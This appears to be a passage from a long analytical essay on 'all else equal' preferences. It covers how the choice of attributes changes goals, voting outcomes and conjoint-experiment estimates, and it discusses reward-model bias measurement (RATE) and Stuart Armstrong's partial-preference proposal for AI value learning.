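For example, let F describe dinners by match and main course, and let G replace the main course with an attribute whose three values are fish, meat with red, and meat with white. The new attribute determines the main course, so F subsumes G. A match is a goal in F, so it must also be a goal in G. The only comparison left in G is between the two fish dinners.

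Proposition 1 supports the claim that a goal carries over to a new framing if the new residual holds fixed everything that the old one did. Wellman and Doyle go further and say that exact framings subsume all others, so a goal in an exact framing is a goal in every framing. The dinners are a counterexample, because a match is a goal with the main course fixed but not with the wine fixed. Both framings are exact, but neither subsumes the other, since neither the wine nor the main course determines the other.

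p is a goal in every framing only if every outcome with p is at least as good as every outcome without it. To see why, take any outcome x with p and any outcome y without it. In some framing, x and y share a residual and every other outcome has its own, and p is a goal in that framing only if x ≽ y. This condition is the every-outcome reading, which the all-else-equal reading was meant to replace. The result is the same if we consider only exact framings with two-valued attributes, because p is then true of exactly half the outcomes and we can pair any outcome that has p with any outcome that lacks it.

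The diner's preference for fish meets this condition. Someone else might prefer fish whenever the wine is the same, but rank meat with white above fish with red. If we describe the dinners by main course and whether the wine matches it, the two unmatched dinners are fish with red and meat with white, and this person prefers the meat. For them, "fish over meat, all else equal" is true if "all else" means the wine and false if it means the match.

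### Counting the framings

Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, studies the ways of describing a finite set by attributes so that each combination of values picks out exactly one member. The aim is to infer from statistical data which events came first, without fixing the variables in advance. A set of four has four such descriptions. One uses a single attribute with four values, and each of the other three uses a pair of two-valued attributes, like the three descriptions of the dinners. A set of eight has 1,681, of which 840 use three two-valued attributes.

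To see where the 840 comes from, label each of eight outcomes with a different string of three binary digits. There are 8! = 40,320 ways to do this, and each digit is an attribute. Putting the digits in another order (6 ways) or exchanging 0 and 1 in some of them (8 ways) changes the labels but not the attributes. These are the symmetries that *Building Voters* describes for preferences over two-valued attributes. Dividing by 6 × 8 = 48 gives 840. For n two-valued attributes, the number of exact framings is

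(2ⁿ)! / (n! × 2ⁿ).

Sixteen outcomes have about 54 billion, and for 1,024 outcomes the number of framings has 2,631 digits.

With so many framings available, we can always find one in which the attributes are independent. Take any strict ranking of 2ⁿ outcomes, number them from 0 for the worst to 2ⁿ − 1 for the best, and write the numbers in binary. Treat each digit as an attribute. Changing a 0 to a 1 always raises the number, whatever the other digits are, so 1 is better than 0 for every attribute, all else equal. The preferences are even additive, because a binary number is a sum with one term for each digit. For the four dinners, the numbers are:

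| Dinner | Number | In binary |
|---|---|---|
| Fish with white | 3 | 11 |
| Fish with red | 2 | 10 |
| Meat with red | 1 | 01 |
| Meat with white | 0 | 00 |

The first digit is 1 for fish, and the second is 1 for a match. Here the method happens to give attributes that a diner might use, but it would also work for a random ranking of the dinners. So we learn nothing about someone's preferences from the fact that they are independent in some framing.

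Finding that a ranking is fully separable is much more informative if we chose the attributes beforehand. Beveridge and Calaway (2018), in *The Voter Basis and the Admissibility of Tree Characters*, call a set of attributes separable if it is preferentially independent of the others. A ranking is fully separable if every set of attributes is separable. In a fixed framing of eight outcomes by three two-valued attributes, three choices determine a fully separable strict ranking: which value of each attribute is better (8 possibilities), the attributes' order of importance (6), and whether the most important attribute outweighs the other two together (2). So 96 of the 40,320 strict rankings are fully separable, or one in 420. Relabelling the outcomes can turn any strict ranking into any other, so each ranking must be fully separable in the same number of the 840 framings, which is 840 × 96 /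 40,320 = 2.

Separability becomes even rarer with more attributes. Beveridge and Calaway cite a result by Hodge and TerHaar that, as the number of attributes grows, the probability that a randomly chosen ranking has no separable sets of attributes other than the empty set and the full set approaches 1.

Another drawback of choosing attributes to fit the ranking is that a small change of mind may require different attributes. Hodge (2002), in *Separable Preference Orders*, describes separable preferences as extremely sensitive to small changes. Suppose the diner decides that red is better than white even with fish, so that the top two dinners change places. Main course and match are no longer independent, because the diner now prefers a mismatch with fish but still prefers a match with meat. Main course and wine are now independent, because the diner prefers red with either main course.

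### Writing the ballot

In a referendum, whoever writes the ballot chooses the attributes for everyone. Beveridge and Calaway imagine a city voting on whether to sponsor a sports team and whether to build a stadium. One voter ranks having both first, then the team alone, then neither, then the stadium alone. This ranking has the same structure as the diner's. The voter can vote honestly for the team, but whether to vote for the stadium depends on whether the city sponsors the team.

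Beveridge and Calaway report that such preferences can lead to a result that matches nobody's ballot, or even to every voter's least favourite result. To see how, imagine three voters who are deciding whether to build a library, a bridge and a park. Each wants a different two of the three, and all of them think that paying for all three would be the worst result. If each votes for what they want most, their answers are:

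| | Library | Bridge | Park | An even number of projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First voter | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Second voter | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Third voter | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | yes |

If the town votes on each of the three projects, all three pass, and everyone gets their worst result. If it votes instead on the library, the bridge and whether the number of projects should be even, all three answers are again yes, but the town builds the library and the bridge and leaves out the park, as the first voter wanted. If the question about an even number replaces the one about the bridge instead of the one about the park, the second voter's favourite wins, and if it replaces the one about the library, the third voter's does. All four ballots cover the same eight outcomes, and the voters' preferences are the same in each.

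*Modularity and Optimality in Social Choice* (2010) discusses a general model of this effect, in which the result of a vote depends heavily on how elements are bundled into the objects that people vote on. Well-designed bundles eliminate almost all cycles, in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and another prefers C to A. Bundling also makes the decision easier, because voters can consider one part at a time.

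### Treating dependence as a clue

In practice, nobody considers all 840 framings equally. Keeney (1981), in *Analysis of Preference Dependencies among Objectives*, treats a dependence between attributes as a reason to look for better attributes. The analyst first finds out why the dependence exists and then divides the attributes into components or transforms them into a set with less dependence.

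Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, describes a house buyer who would like a park and a swimming pool nearby, but cares less about either if the other is there. Morton says this often points to a more general value, here having somewhere to exercise. Replacing the two attributes with that one removes the dependence, but may lose information. If the buyer would still enjoy having a pool as well as a park, the new attribute needs more than two levels, and if either the pool or the park is better for exercise, it needs to distinguish between them.

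Wellman and Doyle suggest three ways of dealing with the raincoat:

- Put the condition into the goal, so that the person wants to be "out of the rain or wearing a raincoat".
- Use a more fundamental goal, such as being dry, for which they cite Keeney.
- Consider only outcomes in which the person is out in the rain.

If the raincoat works, the first two suggestions are equivalent, because the person is dry exactly when they are out of the rain or wearing a raincoat. Being dry is also a much more robust goal than wearing a raincoat. If we ignore the dog, the person gets wet only in the worst of the four situations, so being dry is a goal in every framing that includes it as an attribute. In this example, looking for the reason behind a preference leads to a preference that doesn't depend on how the situations are described.

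The binary coding argument doesn't refute Keeney's approach. The coding starts with a complete ranking and constructs attributes to fit it, whereas Keeney's analyst starts with the person's reasons and then checks whether the new attributes are more independent, which is informative because the check could fail.

A dependence between attributes is not always a sign that they were badly chosen. Morton gives the example of judging medical treatments by how long patients live and how well. Better health is worth more if it lasts longer, and nothing if it lasts no time, so adding a score for length to a score for quality makes no sense. Health economists instead multiply the two to get quality-adjusted life years. We could use those years as a single attribute, but its definition would still contain the dependence, because to calculate it we must first ask people how many years in poor health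 are as good as one year in full health.

If we keep looking for more fundamental attributes, we eventually reach a single one, how good the outcome is. The diner could describe each dinner by how much they would enjoy it, and "more enjoyment is better" would then need no conditions. But to say how enjoyable each dinner is, the diner would have to rank the dinners, which the attributes were supposed to help with.

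### Can any standard pick out one framing?

Keeney's approach suggests choosing attributes that people value for their own sake. If the diner wants white with fish because the two go well together, this favours using match rather than wine as an attribute. But we can't infer the diner's reasons from how they rank the dinners. One diner may value harmony between food and wine. Another may have two separate dislikes, the metallic taste of red wine with fish and the thinness of white wine with meat. Both rank the four dinners the same way, but the second diner's reasons call for three attributes (fish or meat, and whether each of the two clashes occurs), and only four of the eight combinations are possible. So this standard can at best give each person their own framing, and only if they know why they want what they want.

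The choice of attributes can also involve a moral judgement. *Value Focused Thinking: A Chapter by Chapter Summary* repeats an example of Keeney's about measuring loss of life. Saving a ten-year-old and saving an eighty-year-old are equally important if we count deaths, but saving the child counts for eleven times as much if we count expected years of life lost, because the child would lose 66 years and the older person 6. An analyst who picks one of these measures has partly answered the question the decision makers were supposed to consider.

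Another standard is to choose attributes that we can change independently. Woodward (2015) points out in *The Problem of Variable Choice* that causal conclusions also depend on which variables we use, and argues that some choices are better than others. *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* gives the example of total cholesterol, which is a poor choice of cause because "raise total cholesterol" could mean raising either the harmful or the protective kind. "Make the dinner matched" is also ambiguous, because one can change the food or the wine. A diner who orders from separate lists can change either directly, which favours main course and wine as the attributes.

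So for the same diner and the same four dinners, wine is the better attribute by this standard and match is the better one by Keeney's. But if the restaurant sells only the two matched dinners, nobody can change the wine without changing the food, and wine loses its advantage. What we can vary independently depends on the restaurant, but the diner's tastes don't, so this standard is better suited to deciding what to order than to describing what the diner likes.

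We could also choose the attributes that people find easiest to judge. In *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, Keeney and Gregory (2005) say that an attribute should be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. Wine colour does well on most of these, since anyone can see it. "Matched" is less clear once the menu includes salmon and rosé, but it is more direct if the diner cares whether the wine suits the food. The five properties can therefore conflict, and someone has to decide which matter most for the problem.

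Many specialists don't expect a single right answer. Morton says the criteria for a decision need not exist in the world, and that the people involved have to discuss and agree on them. Keeney and von Winterfeldt (2012) argue in *Practical Value Models* that the right model of someone's values depends on the decision, the purpose of the model, the time available and the quality of the person's judgements. Rice (2025) takes a similar view of scientific models in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, justifying the choice of variables by the limits of available measurements, data and methods.

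That is reasonable for an analyst who will use a model once and then discard it. It is riskier to store a statement such as "prefers a suitable wine, all else equal" and apply it later with different attributes, because it may no longer be true. It is safest to store the attributes with the preference. If the attributes are unknown, we can look for the comparisons on which the plausible framings differ and ask about those outcomes directly. For the diner, the only comparison that counts against a match being a goal is between fish with red and meat with red. We can ask about that without mentioning attributes: "There's a bottle of red open. Would you like the fish or the meat?"

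## Do people and trained models compare things with all else equal?

Asking the diner directly about the fish and the meat works for one choice. But if a program relies on general statements, it also matters whether people mean them "all else equal". Theorists have mostly argued about this without testing it. Allen, Chen and colleagues observe in *Beyond theory and data in preference modeling* that researchers usually choose a model of preferences assuming that it describes people accurately.

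### Thirty students and eight menus

*A Psychological Study of Comparative Non-monotonic Preferences Semantics* (da Silva Neves and Kaci, 2009) tested the assumption on thirty first-year psychology students in Toulouse, none of whom had training in logic. The students imagined choosing a meal at a restaurant and ranked eight menus, each with fish or meat, white or red wine, and ice cream or cake. They then compared 31 pairs: the two main courses, the two wines, the two desserts, and all 28 pairs of complete menus.

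From each student's answers, the researchers extracted between three and seven general preferences, such as "meat over fish" or "with red wine, cake over ice cream". They kept a preference if it was consistent with the menus the student preferred. They then worked backwards from these preferences to a ranking of the menus, using four readings of each preference. Two were the all-else-equal reading and the every-outcome reading, which they call "ceteris paribus" and "strong". The other two interpret "fish over meat" more loosely:

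- *Optimistic:* at least one fish menu beats every meat menu.
- *Pessimistic:* at least one meat menu is worse than every fish menu.

The closer a reconstructed ranking came to the student's own, the better the reading fitted. Distances count levels in the ranking, so smaller numbers are better:

| | Ceteris paribus | Strong | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students whose preferences contradicted each other | 36.6% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
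| Average distance for the student's favourite menu | 1.5 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Average distance for all the menus ranked (19 students) | 2.44 | 2.46 | 2.54 | 2.53 |

The researchers conclude that the optimistic and pessimistic readings are psychologically more plausible than the other two. The first two rows support this conclusion. The researchers say the third row broadly confirms it, but in that row the ceteris paribus reading narrowly has the smallest distance, and the one significant difference they report favours the strong reading over the pessimistic one.

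The contradictions also don't show that the students failed to compare menus with all else equal. All-else-equal preferences of the kinds the researchers extracted can contradict each other only if two of them rank the same two menus in opposite orders. No student can have ranked the menus both ways, so at least one of the two preferences was false of that student on the all-else-equal reading. This is a problem for programmers, because a system that collects loosely true generalizations and treats them all as ceteris paribus statements will often produce contradictions. The list of possible preferences also left out preferences for a wine given the main course, though it included preferences for a dessert given the wine, so no student could count as wanting white with fish and red with meat.

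The optimistic reading had an easy test to pass. "Fish over meat" is true on this reading as long as the best menu has fish, so it seldom conflicts with anything. The reading also tends to give rankings with few levels and many ties. In the researchers' worked example, three preferences sort the eight menus into three levels on the optimistic reading and five on the ceteris paribus one. A favourite menu can't be more than two levels from the top of a three-level ranking, so a small distance is easier to achieve.

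The experiment used only thirty students from one university and eight imaginary menus, so it can show at most that the ceteris paribus reading is not obviously the natural one. The students were also not asked what they would mean by "I prefer fish to meat". A more direct test would give people that sentence and ask which pairs of menus it covers.

Armengol and Puyol-Gruart (2015), in *A Simple Experiment to Guide the Design of a Preference Model*, came closer to ordinary speech by asking five volunteers to describe their taste in films in their own words. One volunteer said that films by Hitchcock and two other directors are much better with Grace Kelly, and that thrillers are much better with Cary Grant or Sean Connery. The researchers found that these statements contradict each other on the strong reading. The first implies that *To Catch a Thief* is better than *North by Northwest* because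 it has Kelly, and the second implies that it is worse because *North by Northwest* has Grant. But their table wrongly lists James Stewart as the star of *To Catch a Thief*. The star was Cary Grant, so correcting the table removes the conflict.

The ceteris paribus reading has the opposite problem, because under it the statement about Grace Kelly applies to no pair of films on the researchers' list. None of the 33 films matches either of hers in everything except the leading actress. The same volunteer also said that Woody Allen is a good director "most of the time", which sounds more like a claim about what is normally true than about what holds when all else is equal.

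### Averaging over random profiles

Researchers can also study preferences without asking for general statements. In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between two profiles, such as two job offers or two political candidates, whose attributes a computer has drawn at random. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) traces the method to work by Luce and Tukey in 1964 and notes its wide use in marketing. If the profiles are dinners and the computer draws the wine independently of everything else, the dinners with white wine and those with red have the same mix of main courses on average. Researchers can therefore compare the two groups without finding pairs that differ only in the wine.

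The usual estimate is the average marginal component effect. For white wine rather than red, the definition in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) amounts to

effect = Σ π(a) × [Y(white, a) − Y(red, a)], summed over every combination a of the other attributes.

Here π(a) is the share of profiles with combination a, and Y is the probability that respondents choose such a profile over a random rival. Each difference in square brackets is an all-else-equal comparison, but the average of these differences depends on π. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) points out that the estimate holds the joint *distribution* of the other attributes equal, not the attributes themselves.

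The diner, who wants white wine with fish and red with meat, shows how much this matters. Suppose that half the dinners in the experiment have white wine, and that the diner tosses a coin between identical dinners. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the chance of choosing a dinner when its wine is white instead of red:

| Dinners in the experiment | With fish | With meat | Average effect |
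|---|---|---|---|
| Half fish, half meat | +25 | −25 | 0 |
| 90% fish | +45 | −5 | +40 |
| 90% meat | +5 | −45 | −40 |

The diner's preferences are the same in all three experiments, but the diner appears indifferent to the colour of the wine in one, strongly in favour of white in another, and strongly in favour of red in the third. All else equal, the diner has no general preference for either colour in any of them. An average of zero can therefore hide strong preferences, which is a good reason to test first whether an attribute matters at all, as *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* does.

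The choice of profiles has changed the conclusions of real studies. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, reviewed political science articles from 2014 to 2018 and found that 88% gave every value of every attribute the same probability. Such experiments include many candidates of a kind that voters rarely meet. They reanalysed one by Ono and Burden, in which 1,583 people each judged ten pairs of candidates described by 13 attributes. Among candidates for Congress, being a woman seemed to make no difference. The answer changed when de la Cuesta and colleagues gave the candidates the characteristics of actual members of Congress:

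| Source of the other attributes | Effect of being a woman, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Every value equally likely | −0.09 |
| Republican members of Congress | −1.98 |
| Democratic members of Congress | +5.69 |

Party labels alone account for less than a fifth of the gap between the first row and the last. The rest comes from many smaller differences, such as candidates' positions on defence. For presidential candidates, realistic profiles gave nearly the same result as uniform ones, because the effect of gender depended little on their other attributes.

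The last two numbers come from simulations. De la Cuesta and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the original answers and used it to predict what an experiment with realistic candidates would find. The intervals around both estimates exclude zero, but they describe how precise that hypothetical experiment would be if the model is right. When the researchers reweighted the original data instead, the effects were in the same direction but had much larger standard errors. The evidence that profiles matter is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular number.

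In their second example, being from the respondent's party raised a candidate's chance of being chosen by about 62 points when the profile gave little other information, and by about 38 when it gave a lot. Most of the drop came from showing the candidates' positions on abortion and spending, which respondents had apparently used party to guess. Leaving an attribute out of a profile therefore doesn't hold it fixed, because people guess its value.

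*Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* runs conjoint experiments on language models to evaluate whether simulated respondents can replace human ones. Similar average effects in the two groups would be weak evidence that they can. In the first experiment above, someone who wants red wine with fish and white with meat has an average effect of zero, just like the diner, although the two disagree about the wine at every meal. A stricter test would compare the effects of wine separately for each main course.

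### Rewriting a text twice

The attributes of a dinner can be chosen separately from a menu, so an experimenter can change the wine and leave the rest alone. It is harder to change only one attribute of a text, because making an answer longer usually adds detail, and making it more cheerful may change what it claims.

This is a practical problem for developers who want to know what a reward model rewards. A reward model, usually a language model with extra training, gives each answer to a prompt a numerical score. Developers use the scores in place of human judgements to train other language models and to choose among their answers. Comparing the average scores of long and short answers won't show whether the model rewards length, since the long answers may also be better informed.

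In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) ask a language model, GPT-4o, to rewrite each text so that only the attribute of interest changes. GPT-4o also made other changes, such as correcting typos, so comparing the original with the rewrite would measure the effect of those corrections too. They therefore have GPT-4o rewrite the text again, restoring the attribute's original value, and compare the two rewrites. Since the typos are corrected in both, the effect of correcting them cancels out.

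To check the method, they needed an attribute that should make no difference. They used film reviews, and asked whether a reward model gives a different score to a review that starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. Two of the reviews received these scores:

| Review | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
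| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

If we compare the two originals, starting with a vowel seems to lower the score by 2.4 points. Comparing each original with its first rewrite gives a drop of 2 points for the first review and none for the second, an average of 1. Comparing each review's two rewrites gives an average drop of 0.05. In the full experiment, too, the estimate from the two rewrites stayed close to zero, while the other two moved further from it as Reber and colleagues put typos into more of the words.

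Reber and colleagues then applied double rewriting to several leading reward models. It gave much smaller effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than simple comparisons of averages did. They suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of comparing averages. The developers of one of the models had tried to reduce that bias in another model. By the new measure, they reduced it less than it seemed, and may have accidentally made the model penalize complexity.

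Reber and colleagues prove that their estimates are right on average under two assumptions:

1. The rewriter's unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. It corrects as many typos when it makes a review positive as when it makes one negative.
2. The score is a sum of two parts, one for the unwanted changes and one for everything else.

The second assumption is again that value functions are additive, and it can fail in the same way. A reward model might penalize typos more in a serious answer than in a casual one. Because the rewriter fixes typos, double rewriting would then measure the effect of seriousness among texts without typos, which could differ from the effect among the original texts. As in a conjoint experiment, the estimate depends on which texts we average over. The effect of adding an attribute to texts that lack it can also differ from the effect of removing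 it from texts that have it, and Reber and colleagues estimate the two separately.

The first assumption is the more serious limitation for an attribute such as length. To lengthen or shorten an answer, a rewriter has to add or remove something. If that something is useful detail, it changes along with the length, and a second rewrite can't cancel its effect. We could tell the rewriter to add only padding, but then we would be measuring the effect of padding. Reber and colleagues accept that the wording of the instruction partly determines which attribute they are testing. Making a text "more helpful" is a different change from making it "more helpful, providing additional relevant information". They also acknowledge that we can only use judgement to decide whether a rewrite has changed the right thing, and that a reward model's sensitivity to an attribute may not carry over in any simple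 way to the language model trained on its scores.

### Armstrong's partial preferences

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has proposed using comparisons with the background held fixed to construct a person's whole utility function, which an AI system could then act on. The building blocks are what Armstrong calls partial preferences. In *Partial preferences and models*, Armstrong divides the variables that describe the world into a foreground, which the person is thinking about, and a background. A partial preference for y⁺ over y⁻ then says that

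(y⁺, z) is better than (y⁻, z) for every background z in a set Z.

Someone deciding whether to walk or run home, for example, can ignore the GDP of Sweden and the position of the Voyager 2 spacecraft as long as both stay within a reasonable range. If the spacecraft were about to land on them, they would have a reason to run. Z contains only the backgrounds within that range. This restriction makes the definition more flexible than a rule that covers every combination of attributes. The diner can have one partial preference for white wine, with fish dinners as the background, and another for red, with meat dinners as the background.

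Armstrong admits that people's idea of the range is implicit, incomplete and often wrong, but says that this doesn't matter. Malaria is equally irrelevant to how one gets home whether it kills thousands or millions. That is true for the person walking, but it is less reassuring when a system will act on the preference in circumstances the person never imagined, because the system has to determine where the range ends.

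This first definition could compare only two foreground values, so it could not express "one more person is better" at every population size. Armstrong revised it twice in 2019. The version in *Toy model piece #4* uses a function l that pairs each world x with a world l(x), and it ranks x above l(x). For the preference about population, l(x) is the same world with one person fewer. Like Hansson's representation function, l picks out the pairs to compare directly. Someone still has to specify what "the same world" means once a person is missing, including what becomes of their home, their work and their friends' memories of them.

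In this version Armstrong also dropped the idea that any foreground can be combined with any background. For a preference about the number of people, the background could be a village, a human population confined to Earth, or a civilization spread across the stars. A population of 10²⁰ makes sense for the interstellar civilization but not for the village. Foreground and background therefore form a product only locally, among worlds that are not too different. Armstrong notes the similarity to CP-nets, which would need the full product.

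Comparisons within one background don't determine how to compare worlds with different backgrounds. Armstrong provisionally sets the utility difference between the best and worst worlds in each chain of comparisons to 1 and spaces the other worlds evenly between them. If a village can hold up to a thousand people and Earth up to a trillion, adding one person to the village then increases utility a billion times as much as adding one person to Earth. This ratio doesn't follow from the judgment that more people are better.

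Readers of an earlier version, *Toy model piece #1*, found related problems. One considered two separate chains of worlds, A < B < C < D and X < Y < Z. Armstrong's formula placed D above Z, but adding two near-copies of X, each differing from it in the position of one atom, lengthened the second chain and put Z above D. Armstrong replied that the tiny differences should count as a separate preference with very little weight. Another reader pointed out that if one preference covers good worlds and another covers terrible ones, the formula gives both kinds of world the same average utility. Armstrong proposed adding a third preference, that terrible worlds are worse. Both answers are sensible, but they rely on information that the original comparisons did not contain.

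Armstrong would collect partial preferences by briefly describing a hypothetical situation and seeing which option the person prefers. Some questions set off a longer chain of thought. *Simple and composite partial preferences* gives the example of whether to send ten firefighters into the burning Notre-Dame to save a relic, with a 10% chance that they all die. The answer combines several preferences, so it is hard to tell what the person held fixed. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* stresses that each partial preference belongs to a context, the mental model the person was using at the time.

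*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) raises a more basic objection. It argues that preferences fail to capture much of what human values mean, and that a utility function ignores the possibility that some values are incommensurable. A person who can't rank two very different lives may have no underlying ranking for a questioner to discover, but a utility function has to rank them anyway.

Even a good division into foreground and background may not last. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Armstrong warned that things would go badly wrong if an AI system's model of the world changed while its goals kept their old definitions. For instance, a preference about the number of people seems clear until someone can run a person's mind on a computer. The system would then have to decide whether switching off one of two identical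 copies reduces the number of people.
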